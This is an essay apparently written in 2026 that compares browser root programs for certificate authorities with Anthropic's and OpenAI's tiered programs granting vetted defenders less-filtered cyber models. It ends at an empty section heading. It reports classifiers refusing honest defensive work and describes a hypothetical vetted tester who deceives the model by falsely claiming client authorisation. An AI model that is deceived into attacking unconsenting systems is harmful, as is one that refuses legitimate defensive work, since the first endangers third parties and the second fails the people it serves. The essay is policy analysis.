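# Where the certificate authority precedent breaks down for vetting AI cyber defenders

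## How browsers trust certificates and how AI companies admit cyber defenders

On the web, a certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. Browsers use certificates to tell a real bank from an impostor. They accept signatures from organisations called certificate authorities (CAs), and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to trust. The makers took on this job in the 1990s without a mandate from any legislature, because a browser has to ship with a list of trusted signers, and they still do it.

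During 2026, two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, built up a system that looks similar to the one browsers use to trust certificates. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Both companies block most of this work for ordinary customers but allow it for defenders they have vetted, a permission called an access grant. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the arrangement as a new centre of power in the security industry, where an edge now comes from access to models as well as from talent, data and infrastructure.

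Whether the likeness goes below the surface depends on the mechanics, and the older system's are easier to follow.

### One visit to a secure website

When a customer types in her bank's address, her browser contacts the bank's server, which sends back a certificate. The certificate contains the bank's domain name, a public key, start and end dates, the name of the certificate authority (CA) that issued it, and that CA's digital signature.

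The public key is one half of a pair. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) explains that anyone can encrypt a message with the public half, but only the holder of the private half can decrypt it. The private half can also produce signatures that anyone with the public half can check. Two strangers therefore don't have to send each other a secret key over an open network. But a public key is only a number, so an attacker sitting between the customer and her bank could give her his own key, claim it was the bank's, and read everything she sent. The certificate guards against this because a third party has attested whose key it is.

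The browser then checks that the name in the certificate matches the address in the bar and that the certificate is valid on today's date. It verifies the certificate's signature with the public key of the issuing CA. That issuer is usually an intermediate, whose own certificate was signed by a CA higher up, so the browser verifies that signature too, and repeats the process until it reaches a root, a self-signed certificate that the browser already holds. The server must also sign some data from the current connection to prove that it has the private key, because the bank's certificate is public and anybody could replay it. The page loads if every check passes; otherwise, the customer sees a full-page warning.

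All of this takes a fraction of a second, and the customer makes no decisions. Whoever acts on a certificate is called the relying party, which in principle is the customer, though in practice her browser fills that role. Mueller says the automation is deliberate, because nobody can personally know the millions of sites and devices on the open internet, so software has to decide which ones to trust. People choose the roots by hand, slowly and after debate, and software does the rest.

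The certificate shows only that the customer's browser is connected to somebody who controls the bank's domain name. It is not evidence that the bank is honest, and a fraudster who registers a lookalike name can get a valid certificate for that name.

### Who chooses the roots

No higher authority certifies the root. Mueller compares it to the sovereign in political theory, who decides who belongs to the legal order, and notes that a root can compromise the security of everyone below it. The exposure is even wider on the web, because a browser will accept almost any CA on its list for almost any website. A careless CA in one country can sign a certificate for a bank in another that has never been its customer. Issuing a certificate that breaks the rules, for instance to someone who does not control the site, is called misissuance. Its victims have typically never heard of the CA.

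The choice of roots therefore matters a good deal. Each big software maker makes that choice through a root program, which has rules for deciding which CAs its software trusts and a staff to apply them. Four programs cover most of the web's users. Mozilla runs one for Firefox, and many Linux distributions reuse its list. Google runs one for Chrome, Apple one for its phones, computers and the Safari browser, and Microsoft one for Windows. They share a rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, which has been in force since 2012. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which CAs and browser makers both vote, maintains it. The rulebook sets minimum standards for how a publicly trusted CA must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate may contain, how long it may last, and when the CA must revoke it (declare it invalid before its end date). Each root program, not the Forum, decides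 which CAs to admit or expel. Each usually demands regular outside audits and may add its own rules.

Early designers did not expect private firms to take on this role. X.509, the standard format for certificates, came from the International Telecommunication Union, an intergovernmental body, in 1988, and its designers expected national authorities to be at the top of every chain. In 1995 Utah passed a law that made a government agency the root CA. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws on the same model. According to Mueller, these efforts failed, and the internet industry set up its own hierarchy through contracts, markets and non-governmental standards bodies. Governments run some CAs today, but they do not control the system. This history makes certificates an attractive precedent for AI companies because it shows a working system, at global scale, in which private firms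 decide whom everyone else's software will trust.

### Why AI companies vet defenders at all

The newer programs start from the fact that security work is dual use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the standard explanation that whatever helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. For example, when a flaw has just become public, an administrator who wants to test the repair on her own server and a criminal who wants to attack everyone who has not yet installed it could ask a model for the same exploit in identical words.

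Both companies therefore screen requests to their public models with automated filters called classifiers, and accept that these also block a lot of honest work. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. To get around this problem, the companies grant access based on who is making the request, since the request does not reveal its purpose.

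### Anthropic: from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's first program gave access only to organisations the company chose. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but would not release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios reported that organisations outside the group spent the next two months lobbying to get in.

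On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare and hardware better represented than before. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the partners all had code that could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, but they qualified mainly because of how much they had to protect. A root program judges whether a CA is competent and honest, and doesn't treat the CA's own need for protection as a reason to admit it.

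Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a more modest scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In August it widened access to the stronger Mythos family indirectly by putting Claude Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product, Claude Security, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced. On 6 October it merged Glasswing and the older scheme into a new Cyber Verification Program with an application portal and three tiers. All three tiers include the Mythos models, but they differ in how much of the filtering Anthropic removes and for whom. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes them as follows.

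| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent), building offensive tools, developing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
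| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Every administrator of the organisation's developer account counts as a seat, and if a firm exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. Some requests are forbidden in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks or extortion, and any that come with a stated malicious intent. A grant covers only an organisation's work on its own systems and independent bug hunting within the rules of the system owner's program. A consultancy that wants to test its clients' systems needs a second approval, and nobody may yet build a product in which outside customers prompt the unblocked model themselves.

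Defense Access is meant to be easy to get. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Firms applying for Red Team Access must also document their testing work. The target for those applications is two weeks, but demand has pushed the actual wait beyond that. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. "Private gatekeeping" therefore only partly describes the top tier, though Anthropic does not spell out what happens if it and the government disagree.

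Existing Glasswing members move into the new Specialized Access tier, even though most of them joined to scan and repair their own code. The tier is for teams that attack power grids and flight systems with permission, and the guide warns that operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The existing members seem to have been placed there because they joined early.

### OpenAI: from lighter filters to separate models

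OpenAI started earlier and changed its scheme more often. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 so that verified defenders would get fewer refusals from its ordinary models. It added a dedicated model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the spring, and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published with that second release, shows what each level of access changes. In its example, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The user then asks for the exploit to run against a live web address. The Trusted Access version declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and confirms that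 it works against the local test server.

At that stage, the levels differed mostly in what they permitted. OpenAI stated that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. OpenAI released the full version on 22 June, as described in its *Daybreak* (2026), and CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use it.

Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its whole line of security products, introduced in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 10 August the company divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue lifts the filters from general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on an in-house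 set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

Those numbers unfairly make Blue look almost pointless, because OpenAI built the test from exactly the requests that Blue leaves blocked. They do show the boundary between Blue, which gives users a model that stops interrupting ordinary defensive work, and Red, which gives them one that will attack.

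OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Under the rules in place by late November, organisations in Daybreak Red need a separate approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group of users to fear of what the model could do in the wrong hands. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only businesses can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. The standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, stay in place under Blue and are loosened only under Red. A large contract does not guarantee access, and members may not resell it or pass it on to customers.

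OpenAI has raised its requirements for access to its best model as its models have improved. In May, a vetted individual could get lighter filters on the company's flagship. By December, the same person with the same credentials could get them only on models at least one step behind the flagship. In the certificate system, the rules have tightened, but the power to sign for a website is the same in 2026 as it was in 2016. AI models keep getting more capable, so someone vetted last year may have been vetted for a much weaker tool.

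Google is harder to classify. Axios named only Anthropic and OpenAI as the industry's kingmakers. Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, and its cloud service distributes Anthropic's restricted models to customers Anthropic has approved. In 2025, Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations for research. It is unclear whether Google now has access tiers like Anthropic's and OpenAI's for its current Gemini models.

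### What the grants unlock

These models produce findings, which are software vulnerabilities or working exploits for them. The most recent large batch comes from GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Three results stand out.

The model found 81 previously unreported flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This makes the Firefox result the most solid of the three, because Mozilla also had to fix the flaws it judged. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were worse than people had thought.

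In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, GPT-6 Cyber triggered 1,724 vulnerabilities and turned 948 of them into working exploits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same research tools, so the number rose almost sixfold between two models that OpenAI released within months of each other. In the third result, GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models together developed and tested exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library used in many other programs. The flaw would let an attacker run code remotely.

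What happened to these findings is a little less certain than the headline numbers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, wrote that OpenAI reported all the vulnerabilities to the software's owners, who patched them. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI sent 304 critical results to the Linux developers, with suggested fixes. That is about a third of 948. The accounts are compatible if the developers already knew about the rest, and the word "reproduced" suggests that they did. Even then, the exploits could still do harm, because a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and many old kernels stay in service for years.

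OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities. That is one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's High rating. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, but an outside test of GPT-6 Astra, the model from which OpenAI derived GPT-6 Cyber, points the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top, "elite" class. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra at most security tasks even where Astra does not refuse. In May, the restricted model was little more than a version of the public one that refused less, but approved defenders now get skill that other customers cannot buy, in addition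 to permission.

Anthropic has given such a grant to a few hundred organisations. Its Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The partner figure comes from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. In June the company said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. While flaws await these steps, vetted defenders know about them and the public does not. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

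### Two private decisions about other people's safety

The people who bear the risk have no say in either system. A bank customer doesn't choose the CA whose mistake could expose her password, and a hospital with an old Linux server doesn't choose which firms get access to a model that can break into it. Companies with a commercial interest in the decision make it for them. Browser makers compete for users, and Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

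In both systems, private companies decide whom to trust with a power that can harm others. The certificate system has had decades to learn from its failures. It has a common rulebook, several gatekeepers who watch the same CAs, and a narrow question to decide about each CA. Anthropic and OpenAI have had less than a year, and each writes its own rules. Anthropic has acknowledged that its present arrangement may be temporary. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for such work. Browser makers judge dozens of CAs, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools.

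## Which party in the AI case corresponds to the certificate authority

The certificate authority precedent is an argument from experience. Root programs have worked well enough for online banking, even though they are private. AI companies now keep a similar list of parties who may use their models for attack work, so on this argument they can manage it under similar rules and expect it to work about as well.

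Few people have made this argument in print, and the closest published version opposes gatekeeping. Vibe Agent Making's *The Dual-Use Problem Is a Trust-Architecture Problem* (2026), a software vendor's blog post from April, starts with the "crypto wars", the decades when the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. Netscape had to make a weakened version of its browser for export, and most Americans ended up with it too, because getting the strong version involved too much bureaucracy. The post concludes that restricting a dual-use tool hurts defenders, who follow rules, more than attackers, who don't. It argues that encryption eventually became safe to release because of the infrastructure around it. CAs never stopped anyone from encrypting for a bad purpose, but they made legitimate use provable, so malicious use stood out. The post recommends that AI security tools likewise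 keep signed, tamper-evident records of what each agent did and on whose authority, and it ends by promoting the vendor's own software for this.

The post is right that CAs never policed encryption, but wrong that certificates make malicious use stand out. A certificate doesn't record what its owner did with the key, and a fraudster's lookalike site can have a valid one too. Signed activity records might still be worth having, but they would be a new invention, and only people willing to keep them would produce any. The post also draws on the open part of the certificate system, where anyone may encrypt and any site owner may get a certificate. The precedent for gatekeeping comes from the closed part, which is issuing certificates, because a browser accepts only those issued by organisations on its maker's list.

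Other work on certificates and AI concerns agents and their tools, not which people should get a dangerous model. DigiCert (2026), one of the largest CAs, offers cryptographic identities for AI agents so that a business can attribute every action to the agent that took it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies certificates to the tools that agents use.

Policy papers that do address that question mostly use other comparisons. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the approach "differential access", meaning that developers shape who gets a capability to favour defence. Aspen Digital wants clear criteria for early access and likens them to companies' policies on how outsiders can report flaws. The certificate analogy seems most likely to have appeared in work by the Internet Governance Project, the Georgia Tech research group that Mueller co-founded. Srivastava,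 Grindal and Mueller (2023) had already treated web certificates as a case of private governance in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*. But when the Internet Governance Project (2026) wrote about Glasswing in June, it described "club governance" that needed to evolve and did not mention certificates.

Anyone who wants to use the precedent has to decide who corresponds to whom. There are two plausible ways to do it.

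| On the web | If the defender is like a website owner | If the defender is like a CA |
|---|---|---|
| Root program | Nobody | AI company |
| CA | AI company | Defender |
| Website owner | Defender | Client who asks for a security test |
| Certificate | Access grant | Finding |
| Misissuance | Giving a grant to an impostor | Using a finding against someone who never agreed to it |

### The defender as a website owner

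Comparing the defender to a website owner comes to mind first because the paperwork is similar. A website owner proves that she controls a domain and receives a certificate. A defender applying to Anthropic shows a passport or a business registration number, describes her work and receives a grant.

But a certificate and an access grant serve different purposes. Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner who consulted for CAs in the 1990s, writes on his blog Unmitigated Risk that public trust provides "authenticated identity, not authorization". A valid certificate doesn't make its holder an approved vendor or someone the other party meant to let in. An access grant is an authorisation, and the identity check is one step towards it.

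Comparing the defender to a website owner also misrepresents the danger. A bank's certificate covers only the bank's own domain, so a thief who steals the private key endangers the bank's own customers. An access grant, however, comes with a tool that works on other people's software. And if the AI company is the CA, no root program is above it to set its rules or expel it, so the AI case lacks the oversight that was supposed to make the precedent reassuring.

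### The defender as a certificate authority

The CA reading fits better because a CA can sign for almost any site, so it can harm people it has never dealt with. Hardman recounts in *Where Trust Bottoms Out* how intruders working from Iran broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in 2011. They issued themselves certificates for Google and used them to spy on Iranian dissidents. The attack didn't depend on Google or the dissidents ever having done business with DigiNotar.

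A CA doesn't have to be large to do this. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* discusses a 2025 case involving Fina, a Croatian CA with about 201 unexpired certificates, a tiny share of the web's total. Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used domain name lookup service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did, which left Windows and Edge users exposed.

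Holders of access grants have a similar reach. Kuerbis, also of the Internet Governance Project, quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". OpenAI's Critical rating describes much the same ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can break into several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. A ten-person security firm with the right grant could therefore find a way into hospitals on another continent.

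The applicant is also vetted more like a CA than like a website owner. Browser makers removed a CA called TrustCor in 2022 over concerns about its corporate governance and possible links to intelligence services. Hardman points out that TrustCor didn't have to be hacked to lose their trust. In its October guidance, Anthropic likewise considers whether an applicant could be forced to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A CA issuing an ordinary certificate doesn't need to know any of this about a website owner.

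Another body could take over the AI company's role as the root program. *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, from the software trade association BSA, proposes a voluntary public-private partnership to organise the rollout to trusted professionals. Defenders would still correspond to certificate authorities, since a partnership could admit and expel defenders just as a company does.

But the correspondence covers only part of the certificate system. Hurst separates the web's chain of signatures from its governance hierarchy, which determines why a relying party accepts an authority and when it stops accepting it. AI companies can copy the hierarchy's admissions, rules and expulsions, but they have nothing like the chain of signatures, which ends at the device of the person at risk.

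### The missing browser

On the web, that person has a browser, which Hurst calls an agent of the user in *From Persistent to Ephemeral*. It checks certificates for her at every secure connection, and when its maker stops trusting a CA, an updated browser applies that decision on her next visit.

The owner of software under attack has no such agent. When an exploit reaches a hospital's server, the server doesn't check who found the flaw or whether that person had a grant. A firewall may block the traffic because it looks hostile, but it has no list of approved defenders. Such a list wouldn't help, because a hospital has no more reason to let in an unauthorised attack from a vetted firm than one from a criminal.

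A CA's signature can do harm only if someone's software trusts it. Browser makers give the CA that power by adding it to their lists of trusted CAs, and can take it away by removing it. By contrast, an exploit works on any machine that has the flaw, whether or not the machine's owner trusts the sender.

Anthropic and OpenAI can screen a request before their model answers it, whereas a browser maker can't inspect each request a CA receives before the CA signs. Anthropic also has people review the automated flags by default. Root programs have never had a check so close to the dangerous act. But the AI company runs this check under its own rules, and the check covers only what passes through the model. Some organisations are also exempt from Anthropic's data-retention requirement, which leaves less to review afterwards.

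The relying party's power on the web is limited. Hardman describes a notice that Google Cloud sent customers in May 2026, advising them to accept all of Google's root CAs and to stop pinning (setting their own software to accept only particular certificates). Google made the change on its own schedule, and its customers could do little but comply. Still, even a browser user with no say in the rules gets a check when the danger arises.

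### A penetration tester goes beyond her contract

A single case illustrates the difference between the readings. Suppose a testing firm has Red Team Access from Anthropic, along with the separate approval it needs for client work. To qualify as a testing firm, it had to show one proof of standing in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST (a professional body for penetration testers) or recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. After finishing a job for a retailer, one of its testers points the model at a haulage company that never hired her and tells the model that the company is another client.

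OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid unauthorised security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* counts dual-use work as abuse if the user lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it. Anthropic's approval for a managed service covers only systems that the customer owns or operates. Anthropic tells firms seeking that approval to prepare material on how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but that material doesn't include the customers' names or their written permission. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, though this confirmation is only the applicant's own statement.

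If the tester is like a website owner, the gatekeeper has made no mistake. A CA that correctly verified a domain has not misissued the certificate, even if the site turns out to sell counterfeit handbags. By the same logic, Anthropic correctly confirmed that the firm's accreditation was genuine, and the haulage company should take the matter to the police. But Anthropic defines its role more broadly, since it reserves the right to withdraw access from members whose activity violates its policies.

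If her firm is like a CA, the same act is clearly misissuance. A tester must have consent from whoever controls a system before she attacks it, just as a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain before it signs a certificate. Skipping either step exposes a stranger to harm, and the gatekeeper has good reason to demand an explanation from the whole firm even if one employee acted alone. A vetting program should produce this result, which is the main reason to treat the firm as the CA.

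From this point, the haulage company is worse off than a victim on the web. Someone using a forged certificate has to present it to a browser, which may reject it, and anyone who keeps a copy knows which CA to blame because the certificate names its issuer. An exploit carries no issuer's name, so the haulage company has no reason to suspect that a vetted user of Claude was responsible. It may notice strange traffic, or nothing until a ransom demand arrives.

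Anthropic is more likely to notice, but its chances are still not good. The tester's prompts would look much like those from the retailer's job, including the claim of permission, so Anthropic would have to judge her intent to tell them apart. She could also avoid the model altogether. If both companies run the same software, she could keep an exploit from the retailer's test and launch it at the haulage company from her own laptop.

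### What the analogy needs to be true

The root-program model can still be useful without a browser on the victim's side, but only with other support. The analogy depends on four premises.

1. Trustworthiness can be checked. Root programs judge how well a CA does a narrow job under written rules. AI companies have to predict what a defender will do with a tool that has many uses.

2. Trust can be withdrawn. A CA that browsers no longer accept loses its power over their users. Ending an access grant would have to disarm the defender to a similar degree.

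3. Abuse can be seen. A forged certificate has to reach somebody's browser before it can deceive anyone, which gives people outside the CA a chance to catch it. Misuse of a finding would have to come to light soon enough to limit the damage, and with enough evidence to trace it to a grant.

4. Gatekeepers reinforce each other. A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so one strict root program can discipline a CA that the others tolerate. Refusals by AI companies would have to add up in the same way, even though a defender with bad intentions needs only one capable model.

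## Checking who someone is and judging what they intend

To issue an ordinary website certificate, a CA only needs to know whether the applicant controls a domain name, which software can check in seconds. An AI company needs to know what an applicant will do with a model that can break into computers. Anyone who relies on the precedent's first premise, that a gatekeeper can check trustworthiness, is treating these as the same kind of question.

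### A check that anyone could repeat

Suppose a baker has registered a domain for her shop and wants a certificate for it. CAs accept several kinds of proof that she controls the domain. A common one works like this:

1. Software on the baker's server asks the CA for a certificate. The CA replies with a challenge containing a token, which is a random string too long to guess.
2. The software puts a small file on the baker's website at a standard address. The file contains the token and a fingerprint of the key that identifies her account with the CA.
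3. The CA looks up the domain, connects to the server it finds there and fetches the file. It does this from several places on the internet, because an attacker may be able to divert traffic in one region.
4. If the file has the right contents, the CA issues the certificate. Otherwise it refuses.

This is called domain validation, and it requires no judgement because the file is either there or it isn't. The token is new each time, so last year's file would fail. Anyone else could fetch the file while it is up, and a sceptic who arrived later could ask the baker to post a fresh token. Two CAs running the check on the same afternoon should get the same answer.

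A thief who has taken over the baker's server would also pass, because he does control the site at that moment, which is what the CA checks. The CA doesn't find out whether the baker pays her suppliers or whether the bakery exists.

### Why Let's Encrypt would not police websites

Many people wanted certificates to mean more than this. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a new non-profit CA, was preparing to issue free certificates automatically, and people kept asking how it would stop criminals from getting them. Aas (2015), writing for the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, replied in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a CA was probably the wrong place to fight malicious sites.

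Aas's main reason was that a CA can't see enough of a site's content. It deals with a site only when it issues a certificate, whereas Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly. Content can also change much faster than a CA can issue or revoke certificates, and an otherwise legitimate site may have one bad page. Strict CAs would achieve little, because an attacker they refused could go to a laxer one. As Aas put it, "it only matters how good the worst are". And once every site needs a certificate to function, a CA that wrongly refuses to issue one takes somebody off the web, which he considered censorship.

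As a compromise, Let's Encrypt at first checked each domain against Google's list of dangerous sites, but it dropped the check in January 2019. The worry behind the check was reasonable, since Sophos News (2017) discussed a projection that Let's Encrypt would issue more than 35,000 "PayPal" certificates by the end of 2017. Aas thought browsers should handle such sites with their own warnings, which can apply to a single page.

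Some of this argument applies less strongly to AI companies. They see the prompts, so they know much more about what their users do than a CA knows about a website. A wrongly refused defender also loses less than a wrongly refused website, because she can still use the general models. AI companies therefore have better grounds than CAs for trying to judge intent. The certificate system's own attempts to check more than domain control give some idea of how hard that is.

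### The other Stripe

Certificate authorities (CAs) sold extended-validation certificates as a premium product. For these, a CA also confirmed that a legally registered company ran the website, so browsers displayed the company's name. Customers could easily take the name as a sign that the site was safe.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payment processor, which is a Delaware company. He then bought an extended-validation certificate for his company from Comodo, a large CA. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying that this took less than an hour of his time and cost about $177. According to Willison (2017), $100 of that went on the company and $77 on the certificate. At the time, Apple's Safari showed "Stripe, Inc" instead of the site's web address, so an attacker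 with this certificate would not have needed a convincing domain.

Every fact in the certificate was true, which made the case awkward for Comodo. An employee revoked the certificate under a rule against misleading use. Carroll had said openly that he chose the name because people might confuse the two companies, and he had published a picture of what looked like a copy of the real Stripe's site. Senior managers then looked at the same material and reached the opposite conclusion. In Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018), the company apologised, said he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, and offered him a new certificate. (Sectigo is Comodo CA's later name.)

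By then another CA, GoDaddy, had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, complained about it on Mozilla's public mailing list, though he conceded that it was technically not misissuance. Several participants replied that everything had worked as designed, since company names are not unique. Eric Mill asked why the payment processor deserved the name more than Carroll did. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla disagreed, citing the rule that a CA must revoke a certificate containing misleading information. A third CA, DigiCert (2018), agreed that researchers could legitimately obtain such certificates, and admitted that its process for resolving name clashes was not well defined.

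Carroll was doing security research, but he took the same steps a criminal would have taken before starting to collect passwords. Comodo's staff had his company papers, his explanation and months to think about it, and they still disagreed about what he intended. Sectigo said it would in future put more weight on deceptive, criminal or harmful use. That standard is sensible, but a CA can apply it only after somebody has used the certificate.

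### Malware from a verified publisher

Code signing is a closer test, because its rules tell CAs to keep out people with bad intentions. A software developer buys a code-signing certificate from a CA, which checks her identity, and she uses it to sign her programs. Windows then shows users her name as the verified publisher instead of the warning it gives for unsigned software. The CA/Browser Forum forbids CAs from issuing these certificates for signing suspect code.

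Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, measured how well this works. They gathered signed Windows programs from VirusShare, a public malware collection, and from a security company, and kept those that at least three antivirus engines flagged as malicious. That left 3,216,113 files and 43,286 certificates. Many of the files had copied signatures or certificates from untrusted issuers, which Windows can detect. But 23,252 of the certificates came from publicly trusted certificate authorities, and 11,797 of those were used to sign malware. The rest were used to sign only unwanted software such as adware.

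Zhao and colleagues studied how abusers got their certificates by using the reasons that certificate authorities (CAs) publish when they revoke one. If the CA cited a compromised key, the researchers counted the key as stolen from an honest developer. If the CA had withdrawn the holder's privileges, they looked for the company in OpenCorporates, a large database of business registers. A match suggested that somebody had borrowed a real company's identity, and no match suggested an invented one. They then extended these labels to related certificates.

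| How the abuser got the certificate | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole a legitimate developer's key | 284 |
| Used a real person's or company's identity | 193 |
| Used a fake identity | 125 |
| Unknown | 22,650 |

In 318 of the 602 cases with a known cause, the CA had checked an identity and been fooled. I would not apply that proportion to the other 97% of certificates, because CAs explain only some revocations, and those are probably not a random sample. The split between real and fake identities is also rough, because in a spot check OpenCorporates listed about 90% of companies.

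Even if the shares are uninformative, the methods show how applicants get past identity checks. Holders of fake identities clustered in Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, although Armenia ranked only 85th and Vietnam 48th among the countries of legitimate certificate holders. CAs often check government registers to confirm that a company exists, and some registers are easier to exploit than others. Other applicants changed a capital "I" in a company name to a lowercase "l", or added invisible characters, so that a known abuser looked like a new customer. In one case Sectigo revoked two certificates that had been used to sign malware, and the attacker obtained 16 more from the same CA under fake identities.

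In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras traced 189 properly signed malware samples to 111 certificates. They attributed 72 of the certificates to compromised keys and 27 to CAs failing to verify identity. Of those 27, 22 involved stolen identities and five involved shell companies. One certificate was in the name of a Korean delivery company that seemed to have nothing to do with software. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) described a shift away from stolen keys and found evidence that an underground market had become malware authors' leading source of certificates.

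The best recent example is Microsoft's own signing service. Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found so little abuse relative to Microsoft's market share that they thought the company might be highly effective at preventing it. From May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand certificates from the service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) says applicants had to pass detailed identity checks, and infers that the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), about the company's lawsuit, also describes fabricated identities, impersonated organisations and hundreds of fraudulent accounts.

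Fox Tempest charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware, rather than attacking anyone directly. Its customers included several ransomware groups. One customer distributed a fake Microsoft Teams installer that opened a back door into the victim's computer. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a vetted firm that secretly ran a model for paying customers. Wrongly admitting one such firm could give many attackers access to the model.

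Better identity checks would have stopped some of this, but not the adware, because the CAs usually knew who was publishing it. Kim and colleagues note that publishers of unwanted software typically hold certificates that CAs issued to them legitimately, under their own names.

### What an applicant's papers show

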